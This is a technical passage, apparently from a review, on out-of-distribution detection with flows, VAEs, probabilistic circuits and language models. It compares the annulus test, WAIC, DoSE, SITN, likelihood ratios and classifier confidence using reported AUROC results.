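For a flow with a Gaussian prior, one can skip the entropy estimate, because the typical set of the prior is the shell at radius √3072. Choi and colleagues mapped each image to its vector z and used the distance from z to this sphere as a score, a method known as the *annulus test*. They compared it with WAIC, a score computed from five separately trained models:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

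where the mean and variance are over the five models. A low WAIC counts as a sign of novelty. The hope is that the models will agree about familiar images, which training has fixed, and disagree about unfamiliar ones. These are the AUROCs they reported for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Annulus test | WAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 0.075 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
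| CelebA | 0.756 | 0.229 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.123 | 0.956 |

The annulus test did badly because the flows didn't put their training images on the expected shell. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images had average radii between 42 and 54, all below the shell's radius of 55.4. Unfamiliar images that lie closer to the shell than the CIFAR-10 images therefore score as more typical. The test also ignores the volume term of the likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version with a threshold calibrated on held-out images, it rejected only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 for the CIFAR-10 model and no MNIST batches for the FashionMNIST model.

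WAIC was almost perfect in these experiments, but Choi and colleagues argued that in theory it shouldn't work. They fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian and found that WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the centre and fell steadily outwards, so it can't test for typicality. They took WAIC's success as a sign that the typical set isn't the whole explanation for the reversal.

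The variance penalty can be large enough to correct the ranking. SVHN's advantage of 3,300 bits is about 2,300 nats. If the models agreed perfectly about CIFAR-10, their log-likelihoods for an SVHN image would need a standard deviation of 48 nats to cancel this advantage, only about 1% of the image's total of 5,100 nats. But the penalty squares the disagreement, so its size relative to the advantage depends on the units. In bits per dimension, the same disagreement gives a penalty of 0.0005 against a gap of 1.075.

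Others could not reproduce the result. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models and found that the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher. Neither early stopping nor switching to the optimiser Choi and colleagues used changed this. Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.332 for SVHN with five newer flows, whose disagreement was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. They suggest that their flows give more stable likelihoods than Glow, which might explain their own result but not the first failure, which also involved Glow. Until someone finds the cause, the perfect score on SVHN is poor evidence for the method.

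### Several statistics at once

Two datasets with the same likelihoods may still differ in another quantity that the model computes. Morningstar and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian in 100 dimensions. At the centre, every coordinate is 0. That value is ordinary for the first coordinate but very unusual for the largest, which is usually about 2.5 in a random sample.

Their method, *density of states estimation* (DoSE), computes several such statistics for every training image and fits a smooth one-dimensional density to each statistic. A new image's score is the sum of the log-densities of its statistics, and a low score marks the image as unfamiliar. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system have the same value of some quantity, such as energy.

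For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-density of z and the volume term. If an image has an extremely high volume term and an equally extreme, low log-density of z, the two cancel and its likelihood is normal. The typicality test accepts the image, but DoSE gives it a low score because both parts are unusual. This version of DoSE adds the log-densities of the individual statistics, which treats them as independent, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. A second version uses a one-class support vector machine to draw a boundary around all the statistics jointly.

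Morningstar and colleagues report that DoSE detects unfamiliar images better than other methods that use neither class labels nor examples of such images. In a later comparison by Bomatter and colleagues, however, DoSE only slightly outperformed the typicality test for the model trained on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.802 against 0.790 on SVHN and 0.432 against 0.421 on faces. All three statistics are single totals for the whole image, so the score omits much of the information in z.

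### Testing the noise behind a single image

A vector of 3,072 ones has length √3072, so any test based on length alone accepts it as a sample from a standard Gaussian, even though its identical entries are clearly not random draws. Bomatter and colleagues use the information in the individual entries. If the entries of z should be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a single image provides a sample of 3,072 numbers, and ordinary statistical tests apply to it.

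They used *continuous normalizing flows*, which turn noise into an image gradually, with a network giving the direction of each small step. Running the steps backwards turns an image into noise. Their method, *Signal in the Noise* (SITN), then computes two statistics:

- The *Anderson–Darling statistic* measures how far the distribution of the entries is from a standard normal distribution. It would reject the vector of ones.
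- The second statistic measures whether the entries form a pattern. It splits z into waves of different frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. The ratio is about 1 for pure noise and larger if some frequencies dominate.

The second statistic is necessary because sorting 3,072 random draws from lowest to highest leaves their distribution unchanged but makes neighbouring entries nearly equal. SITN converts each statistic into its percentile among held-out familiar images and takes the higher of the two as the score. Taking the higher one raises the false alarm rate. If the two statistics were independent, a cut-off at the 95th percentile would reject almost 10% of familiar images. SITN therefore calibrates the combined score on a second set of held-out images.

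Bomatter and colleagues compared AUROCs for single images:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
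| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN did much better on the pairs where the likelihoods overlap or reverse. Its weakest result was 0.671, for faces under the CIFAR-10 model. The researchers shrank the faces to 32 × 32 pixels instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, which makes the task harder but fairer. In earlier experiments by Heng and colleagues, this change alone lowered a detector's AUROC on the pair from 0.999 to 0.502, because enlarged images are blurry and easy to recognise.

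On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, the average AUROC was 0.59 for the likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.78 for DoSE and 0.85 for SITN. The ranking varied with the corruption. SITN detected JPEG compression with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.44 for typicality, but typicality was better at detecting altered contrast (0.69 against 0.60).

The comparison also showed that two-sided tests can reject familiar images. The images that the typicality test rated most unusual were mostly CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. Their likelihoods are even higher than those of house numbers, so a test that rejects high likelihoods rejects them first. SITN showed no general bias against simple images, but it also gave high scores to some CIFAR-10 pictures with large areas of constant colour, because the flow failed to turn those areas into proper noise.

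SITN also depends on more than the flow's density. A Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so adding a fixed random rotation at the noise end of the flow would not change the likelihood of any image. But the rotation would make the entries of almost any noise vector look like independent normal draws, apart from their overall scale. The annulus test would be unaffected, while SITN would have little left to measure beyond that scale. SITN therefore works because the network leaves traces of the image in the noise, and a different architecture could leave fewer. Bomatter and colleagues saw such traces, including checkerboard patterns in the noise from some images of house numbers.

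In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested the methods on recordings of brain activity from two hospital datasets. They altered the recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as swapping channels or using the wrong sampling rate. Likelihood, typicality, DoSE and SITN, all computed from one flow, detected these changes considerably better than classifier scores did, and detection improved as the changes became more severe.

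### Many likelihoods from one model

A *probabilistic circuit* is a generative model that combines one-variable distributions by multiplication and weighted averaging. Every intermediate node is also a distribution over some of the variables, so one circuit gives many likelihoods for each input. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) use these likelihoods to test a batch of inputs. For each of many nodes, they average the likelihood over the batch, and then they measure the distance between these averages and the ones the circuit predicts. The circuit's structure lets them calculate the predicted averages and their covariances exactly, so they can set an approximate threshold without held-out data.

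They trained circuits on one class from each of five tabular datasets and treated the other classes as unfamiliar. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Batch size | Detected, circuit test | Detected, typicality | False alarms, circuit test | False alarms, typicality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
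| 1,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 17.8% | 75.3% |

The circuit test detected far more batches of 10 and 100 than the typicality test, which supports the idea that a single likelihood discards useful information. It was useless for single inputs because it flagged familiar and unfamiliar rows about equally often. The comparison also put the typicality test at a disadvantage, because that test had to use samples from the circuit as its reference, and only as many as there were inputs in the batch. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that generated samples make a poor reference.

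False alarms become more common as the batch grows because a large batch averages out chance variation but leaves every systematic difference between the data and the model, including the model's errors about familiar data. With more variables, more such errors are possible. On familiar batches of 1,000 MNIST digits, the circuit test raised false alarms 17.8% of the time when the digits were reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and 82.3% of the time at the full 28 × 28 pixels.

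## Do likelihood ratios repair the failure?

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a high likelihood to images of house numbers, but almost any image model would probably do the same, because the images are simple. A *likelihood ratio* accounts for this by dividing an input's likelihood under the model of the training data, p, by its likelihood under a comparison model, p₀. A low ratio marks the input as unfamiliar, even if both likelihoods are high.

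The entropy-plus-divergence identity shows why this can work. Images from a distribution q cost H(q) + KL(q‖p) bits on average under p, and H(q) + KL(q‖p₀) bits under p₀. Subtracting the first cost from the second gives the average log-ratio:

E_q[log₂ p(x) − log₂ p₀(x)] = KL(q‖p₀) − KL(q‖p).

The entropy H(q) cancels, so simple images no longer have an automatic advantage. The result depends on how well p fits the images compared with p₀, and therefore on the choice of p₀.

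### Subtracting the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chose a comparison model that captures only an input's background. They assume that every input x consists of a background part x_B and a *semantic* part x_S, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. In a picture of a shirt, x_B might be the empty area around the shirt. If the two parts are independent, the log-ratio splits into two brackets:

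log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)].

The comparison model p₀ has the same architecture as p but trains on damaged copies of the training data. Each pixel has probability μ of being replaced with a random value. With enough damage, the shapes disappear but the general statistics remain. An optional penalty on large weights also keeps p₀ from learning fine detail.

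The method then requires both models to fit the background about equally well, so that the first bracket is close to zero. It also requires p to be more sharply concentrated than p₀ on the semantic content of the training data, so that the second bracket is large for familiar inputs.

Suppose a shirt image has 400 background pixels and 384 shirt pixels, and a digit image has 640 background pixels and 144 digit pixels. Each background pixel takes 0.1 bits to encode under both models. Each shirt pixel takes 5 bits under p and 6 under p₀. Each digit pixel takes 6 bits under both, because neither model was trained on digits.

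| Picture | Cost under p | Cost under p₀ | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shirt | 1,960 bits | 2,344 bits | 384 bits |
| Digit | 928 bits | 928 bits | 0 bits |

The digit has a far higher likelihood under p, but the shirt has the higher ratio.

In practice the background can't cancel exactly. With μ = 0.3, the damage changes about 30% of the black pixels in an empty background, so even a perfect model of the damaged images gives a black pixel a probability of only about 0.7. Such a pixel takes 0.51 bits to encode, compared with almost none under a good p. This difference of about half a bit per pixel makes images with large backgrounds look more familiar, which works against detecting digits. It was evidently too small to spoil the ranking in the experiments on digits.

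### Clothing, house numbers and bacteria

Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a variant of PixelCNN, for images. For DNA, they used an LSTM network to predict each letter from the letters before it. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten training runs.

| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
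| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

In the one FashionMNIST run the paper plots, using the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. An image's log-likelihood in that run had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of zero-valued pixels, so the likelihood largely measured how empty the image was. The digits with the highest likelihoods were mostly 1s. The log-ratios clustered around zero for digits and were mostly positive for clothing, as in the shirt example.

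Ren and colleagues also tested WAIC, the ensemble score whose perfect result on SVHN is disputed. With five models, its AUROC was 0.221 on MNIST and 0.146 on SVHN.

The DNA test is more realistic than the image tests, because researchers keep discovering new kinds of bacteria. The model trained on 250-letter fragments from ten genera, and the unfamiliar fragments came from 60 genera discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on *GC content*, the share of the letters G and C in a fragment. GC content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, but related groups tend to have similar values, so it is a weak indicator of whether a fragment comes from a new genus. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC content.

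The ratio scored 0.755, higher than every other method in the comparison, including an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which scored 0.695. But the ratio still put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Genera that were genetically further from the training data were easier to detect.

### Choosing the amount of damage

Ren and colleagues tuned the damage rate μ and the strength of the weight penalty on unfamiliar data other than the final test set. They used the letters of NotMNIST before testing on MNIST, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 before testing on SVHN, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 before testing on later ones.

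They also tried tuning without real unfamiliar data, using clothing images with 2% of the pixels replaced at random. The settings chosen this way gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST, which they take as evidence that tuning is easy.

Their tuning results for NotMNIST are less reassuring. Across nine combinations of settings, the AUROC for separating letters from clothing ranged from 0.358 to 0.798. The combination chosen using artificially damaged images detected digits well but scored only 0.414 on letters, which means it tended to rank them as *more* familiar than clothing. Even the best combination for letters, which later scored 0.996 on MNIST, missed many of them.

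### Compressed length as a comparison

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, corrected for simplicity directly. Across 12 image collections, the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of between −0.90 and −0.96 with the size of the image file after lossless compression. They therefore subtracted that size:

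S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where both terms are in bits per dimension and L(x) is the compressed length. A high S marks an image as unfamiliar.

This score is also a likelihood ratio. A code that uses L bits for an image corresponds to a model that gives the image a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. With that model as p₀, S is the negative of the log-ratio. If a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under p and 5 after compression, S is −1.5. If a house number takes 2.4 and 3.2, S is −0.8, so it counts as less familiar than the photograph despite its higher likelihood.

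With Glow and a modern compressor called FLIF, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. Against CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but the 0.736 is hard to interpret because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the model's training images. Measured the same way, new CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618, when it should have been 0.5. PixelCNN++ had much less of this problem, and its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

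The results depend heavily on the compressor. For the same Glow model and SVHN, PNG gave 0.787 and JPEG2000 gave 0.974. But for a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, JPEG2000 gave 0.493, no better than chance, while FLIF gave 0.997.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends likelihood ratios to diffusion models. Image complexity strongly affects the terms of their likelihood bound from low-noise steps. The paper proposes a ratio that corrects for this and reports results comparable to the best methods based on generative models.

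### A general image model as a comparison

A compressor captures only some of what images have in common. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, instead trained the comparison model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection. Their score is

log p_in(x) − log p_g(x),

where p_in is the model of the training data and p_g is the general model.

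They chose this comparison because Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or Tiny Images ranked images almost identically by likelihood, with rank correlations above 0.96. Local texture seems to dominate these rankings. To check this, the researchers used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, and combined the strengths of the waves in one image with their positions in another. The result looked like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths and below 0.05 with that of the other image.

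These are the AUROCs for Glow models with different comparisons:

| Trained on | Tested against | None | PNG | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

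The general Glow model worked best overall, but no comparison helped much in telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart. Comparing against PNG made detection worse for the model trained on SVHN, where plain likelihood had worked well.

The last column shows how much it matters that the two models share an architecture. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR images much better than Glow does, but its advantage on SVHN is smaller. Dividing a Glow likelihood by a PixelCNN++ likelihood therefore lowers the scores of CIFAR-10 images relative to SVHN images, and the reversal returns. When Schirrmeister and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for both models, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.944.

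### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, developed a score for VAEs. A VAE has an *encoder*, which proposes a distribution of codes for an image, and a *decoder*, which turns codes into images. Together they give a lower bound ℒ on the log-likelihood. The score refits the encoder to the one image under test, with the decoder fixed, and measures how much the bound improves:

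regret(x) = ℒ(x; refitted encoder) − ℒ(x; trained encoder).

The trained encoder should already work well on familiar images, so a large regret suggests that an image is unfamiliar. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, regret had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.193 for the likelihood. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROCs were 0.988 for regret and 0.201 for the likelihood. Faces and indoor scenes were harder to tell from CIFAR-10, with regret AUROCs of 0.714 and 0.691.

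Xiao and colleagues interpret regret as a likelihood ratio, but this description is loose because the decoder, which defines the density, stays the same. The bound falls below the true log-likelihood by the divergence between the encoder's proposal and the correct distribution of codes for the image. Refitting the proposal reduces this divergence, so regret measures how poor the original proposal was. The true log-likelihood appears in both terms and cancels, along with its tendency to be higher for simple images.

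Keeping the decoder fixed is essential. Refitting it along with the encoder lowered the AUROC on SVHN to 0.195, because a whole VAE can adapt to almost any single image.

### The best test against one alternative

The *Neyman–Pearson lemma* explains why ratios can work so well. Among all tests that choose between two fully specified distributions at a given false alarm rate, a threshold on the ratio of the two densities detects the largest share of inputs from the alternative. If p₀ were the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and p the true distribution of familiar ones, no other score could do better.

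Nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar inputs in advance, so every method substitutes a guess. Zhang and Wischik call this guess an *OOD proxy*. Following them, *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes several of the methods above in the same terms. The proxy for plain likelihood is the uniform density that Bishop proposed. Ren and colleagues use corrupted training data, and Schirrmeister and colleagues use small images in general.

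The local PixelCNN described earlier can also serve as a proxy. The full model improves on it for CIFAR-10 images but not for house numbers, so the ratio of the two models' likelihoods ranks the two datasets correctly on average.

The earlier four-symbol model, which gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, shows what happens when the guess is wrong. Suppose we want to detect sources that mostly emit A, so we choose a comparison model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025. The table gives average bits per symbol.

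| Source | Cost under the model | Cost under the comparison | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The training source | 1.75 | 2.49 | 0.74 |
| Only A | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| Only C | 3.00 | 5.32 | 2.32 |

The ratio correctly ranks a source of only A as less familiar than the training source, which the likelihood got wrong. But it ranks a source of only C as more familiar than the training source, although the likelihood alone would have ranked it as less familiar. A comparison model can therefore fix the detection of one kind of novelty while causing another kind to be missed.

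The lemma also assumes exact densities. Trained models have errors, and the ratio of two models' densities contains the errors of both. These errors partly cancel if the models have the same architecture, which would explain why a Glow model has to be compared with another Glow model.

### Failures on other datasets and models

Kim and Yoon repeated two of the methods with a residual flow. They used PNG for the compressed length and a damage rate of 0.2 for the background model.

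| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Compressed length | Background model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Both corrections helped on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair researchers usually test them on. A flow trained on MNIST detected clothing images nearly perfectly without a correction, but with either one it rated clothing as more likely than digits to belong to the training data. The background model also failed on both pairs that used CelebA as the training set.

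The damage rate was the same for every pair, and tuning it might have prevented some of these failures. But a user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like can't be sure to tune it on the right ones, as the results on NotMNIST showed.

Three separate studies with flows found similar results for the PNG correction on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, between 0.75 and 0.79. The results vary much more in the opposite direction, with SVHN as the training set. Kim and Yoon measured 0.99 with their residual flow, while Schirrmeister and colleagues measured 0.74 and Xiao and colleagues 0.52, both with Glow.

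Likelihood ratios also work poorly with VAEs. With a VAE and a background model, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.265, below the chance level of 0.5. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's narrow code smooths out the background, so the two models differ too little on individual pixels.

The compressed-length score did well on SVHN with a VAE but almost always rated random noise as more familiar than CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.032 for PNG. The noise result needs checking because the paper reports 5.98 bits per dimension for the noise, while independent uniform values from 0 to 255 take at least 8 bits each on average under any model. Either the noise was less random than described or the likelihood and the compressed length were in different units, and either problem could make the score appear to fail when it doesn't.

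### Adding noise instead of subtracting a likelihood

Kim and Yoon's own method raises the entropy of unfamiliar images before the flow evaluates them. It rests on a lower bound. Let P be the true training distribution and Q a distribution of unfamiliar images with d values each. If one adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the images from Q, the average log-likelihood of familiar images exceeds that of the noisy images by at least

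(d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p),

with all quantities in nats. The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy images, and it grows with σ. With enough noise the bound becomes positive, so the reversal must disappear on average.

The method, *semantic proportional entropy manipulation* (SPEM), adds noise to every image, because the detector has not yet identified which ones are unfamiliar. It adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training images. To measure similarity, a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet computes features of each image. If s is the highest cosine similarity between an image's features and those of any training image, the noise has standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − s), on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The standard deviation is 0.04 for an image with s = 0.9 and 0.16 for one with s = 0.6.

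The flow contributed almost nothing to SPEM's results on the ten dataset pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. SPEM's AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten, but the similarity s without any flow did at least as well on nine and was only 0.0003 lower on the tenth.

A second version supports this reading. It gives the flow only the noise, without the image, and it matched or beat SPEM on nine pairs. Noise with four times the standard deviation has 2 bits per dimension more entropy, about twice the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow. The flow then mainly converts the amount of noise, which comes from s, into a likelihood. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not image content, determines the ranking.

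To test whether the flow helps when similarity is a weaker signal, they replaced s with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, these numbers alone had an AUROC of 0.76, SPEM had 0.82, and the same flow's likelihood without any added noise had 0.997. Combining the flow with poor similarity scores therefore lowered its AUROC by about 0.18, while improving on the scores alone by 0.06.

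SPEM also depends on what the pretrained features capture. With MNIST as the training set, its AUROC was above 0.96 for most kinds of corrupted digit, but only between 0.62 and 0.77 for rotated, sheared, shifted and rescaled digits. The similarity score had nearly the same weakness.

### A language model before and after fine-tuning

For text, a suitable pair of models often exists already. Developers commonly take a large language model trained on a broad collection of text and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a narrower collection. Zhang and colleagues use the original model as the comparison for the fine-tuned one. Their score is

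S(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

and a high value marks a text as unfamiliar. The two models share an architecture and most of their training, which should help their errors cancel. The proxy is also much better than a uniform distribution over strings of characters, since nearly all such strings are gibberish and a real unfamiliar input is usually ordinary language.

They fine-tuned models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, and tested them on three other collections. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

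| Unfamiliar texts | Likelihood | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| RTE (pairs of short texts) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

The larger Llama 2 did equally well, and Mistral, a model from another developer, scored at least 0.995. However, these tests are easy, since a method based on distances between the features of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, had already scored between 0.990 and 1.000 on the same collections. The very low AUROCs for likelihood may also partly reflect text length, because a text's likelihood is a product of one probability per word, so shorter texts tend to have higher likelihoods.

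Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio improves with model size, and note that it did worse than a rival method in earlier work with smaller models. They also applied the ratio to spam detection. It worked without any examples of spam, and became competitive with the best specialised detectors when they fine-tuned the comparison model on spam. One would expect this improvement from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because fine-tuning on spam gives a better guess about the alternative.

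Short inputs are harder to classify by likelihood ratio. If fine-tuning makes each word of a familiar text 20% more probable, the log-ratio rises by about 53 bits for a text of 200 words, but by only 2.6 for a question of ten words. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the fine-tuned model answer the question, then compute the ratio from the question and answer together. In one example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. It calculated that 60% of the states have them and answered 30. The odd answer provides more text for computing the ratio, and Zhang and colleagues report that using both question and answer consistently improved detection for certain short questions.

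## Is low confidence a reliable sign of novelty?

A confidence threshold invites two inferences: that an input with low confidence is new, and that an input with high confidence is familiar. Either can fail while the other holds. For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, the four cases might look like this:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar input | a cat and a dog in one picture | a clear picture of a cat |
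| New input | a jellyfish, which has few features of either animal | an airplane that happens to have some feature typical of dogs |

The picture with both animals gets low confidence even though it is familiar, and the airplane gets high confidence even though it is novel. Raising the confidence threshold catches more airplanes but also flags more familiar pictures, and lowering it does the reverse.

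Li and colleagues trace both failures to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. *Label uncertainty* is uncertainty about which of the known classes an input belongs to. The other kind is uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. A classifier's probabilities describe only label uncertainty.

### Familiar images with several correct labels

ImageNet gives each picture one label, although many pictures show several of its 1,000 kinds of object. If a picture shows a keyboard on a desk, and the official label is equally likely to be either object, a perfect classifier would give each a probability of 0.5. Higher confidence would be wrong however good the training, because the uncertainty comes from the labelling.

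Li and colleagues tested five models, from the small ResNet-18 to the large DINOv2 model ViT-G/14, using ImageNet pictures for which people had marked every label that applied. Pictures with several valid labels got much higher uncertainty than other ImageNet pictures. The researchers then checked how well uncertainty separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs whose classes are not among ImageNet's 1,000. The AUROC was only about 0.6, so when a picture from each set was paired, the familiar one looked more novel than the new one roughly 40% of the time.

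### New images with high confidence

Networks can also be confident on novel inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on trucks, so no threshold could separate them. Larger models fail in the same way on some kinds of image. Classifiers trained on ImageNet distinguished close-up pictures of striped patterns from familiar photographs about as well as chance, whether the score was confidence or another function of the logits.

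They also measured FPR@95 for 14 ImageNet models and three sets of new images. For confidence, the average was 66.5%. Three other scores computed from the logits also averaged over 60%. These are some of the results for confidence:

| Model | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 48.0% | 44.8% |

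The largest model does much better than the smallest, but it still accepts about half of the new images. Part of the remaining error comes from softmax. Scoring images by the largest logit instead of confidence lowered ViT-G/14's acceptance rate to 44.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 34.4% on the textures. But it slightly raised ResNet-18's rate on ImageNet-OOD, to 84.6%, so the largest logit isn't a safe replacement for confidence in every model.

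The text results look worse still. BART, a language model trained here as a classifier, received pairs of sentences from the Multi-NLI collection and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Its accuracy on new Multi-NLI pairs was 96.3%. With a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, it accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. (The paper's text gives more than 92% for QNLI, but its table has the lower figures.) A score unrelated to the input would also accept 95% of SNLI pairs, so confidence was essentially useless for telling them from Multi-NLI pairs.

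Accepting the SNLI pairs was less clearly a mistake. SNLI uses the same task and the same three answers, but with different sentences. If BART labels those pairs correctly, a user would want it to accept them.

### Measuring distance between features instead

Some detectors ignore the probabilities and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. This avoids the problem with ambiguous labels, but it fails if new and familiar images have the same features. Even a linear classifier that had access to the new images during training, and used the features of ViT-G/14, had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is a perfect score.

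Real detectors do worse than that classifier, and Li and colleagues show that much of the gap comes from irrelevant features. The usual score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It measures the distance to the nearest class average after rescaling each direction by how much the training features vary along it. The score combines hundreds of directions, but only a few of them separate the new images from the familiar ones. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions for a given set of new images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

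A deployed detector can't make this choice, because which directions are useful depends on what kind of input is new. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same score worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Adding the confidence score to the distance score helped some models on textures, but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

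### What a warning is worth

How much a warning is worth depends on how rare new inputs are. Suppose that 1% of inputs are new, that the detector accepts 60% of these, and that it flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flagged inputs (about 7.5%) are new, compared with 60 of the 9,465 accepted inputs (0.63%). A flag makes an input about seven times as likely to be new, but the input is still probably familiar. The absence of a flag lowers the probability of novelty only from 1% to 0.63%.

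This is mostly because new inputs are rare. Even a detector that caught every new input would raise 595 flags if it also flagged 5% of familiar inputs, and only 100 of those flags, or 17%, would be right. If 30% of inputs were new, the original detector's flags would be right 77% of the time. But 21% of the inputs it accepted would then be new, so high confidence would be poor evidence of familiarity. The reliability of a detector's warnings and reassurances therefore depends on how common new inputs are, even when its AUROC and FPR@95 stay the same.

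The 495 false alarms may still be useful, because the classifier may be wrong about a familiar input when its confidence is low. If it misclassified half of the flagged familiar inputs, 288 of the 535 flags, or 54%, would mark predictions worth checking.

### Confidence as a predictor of errors

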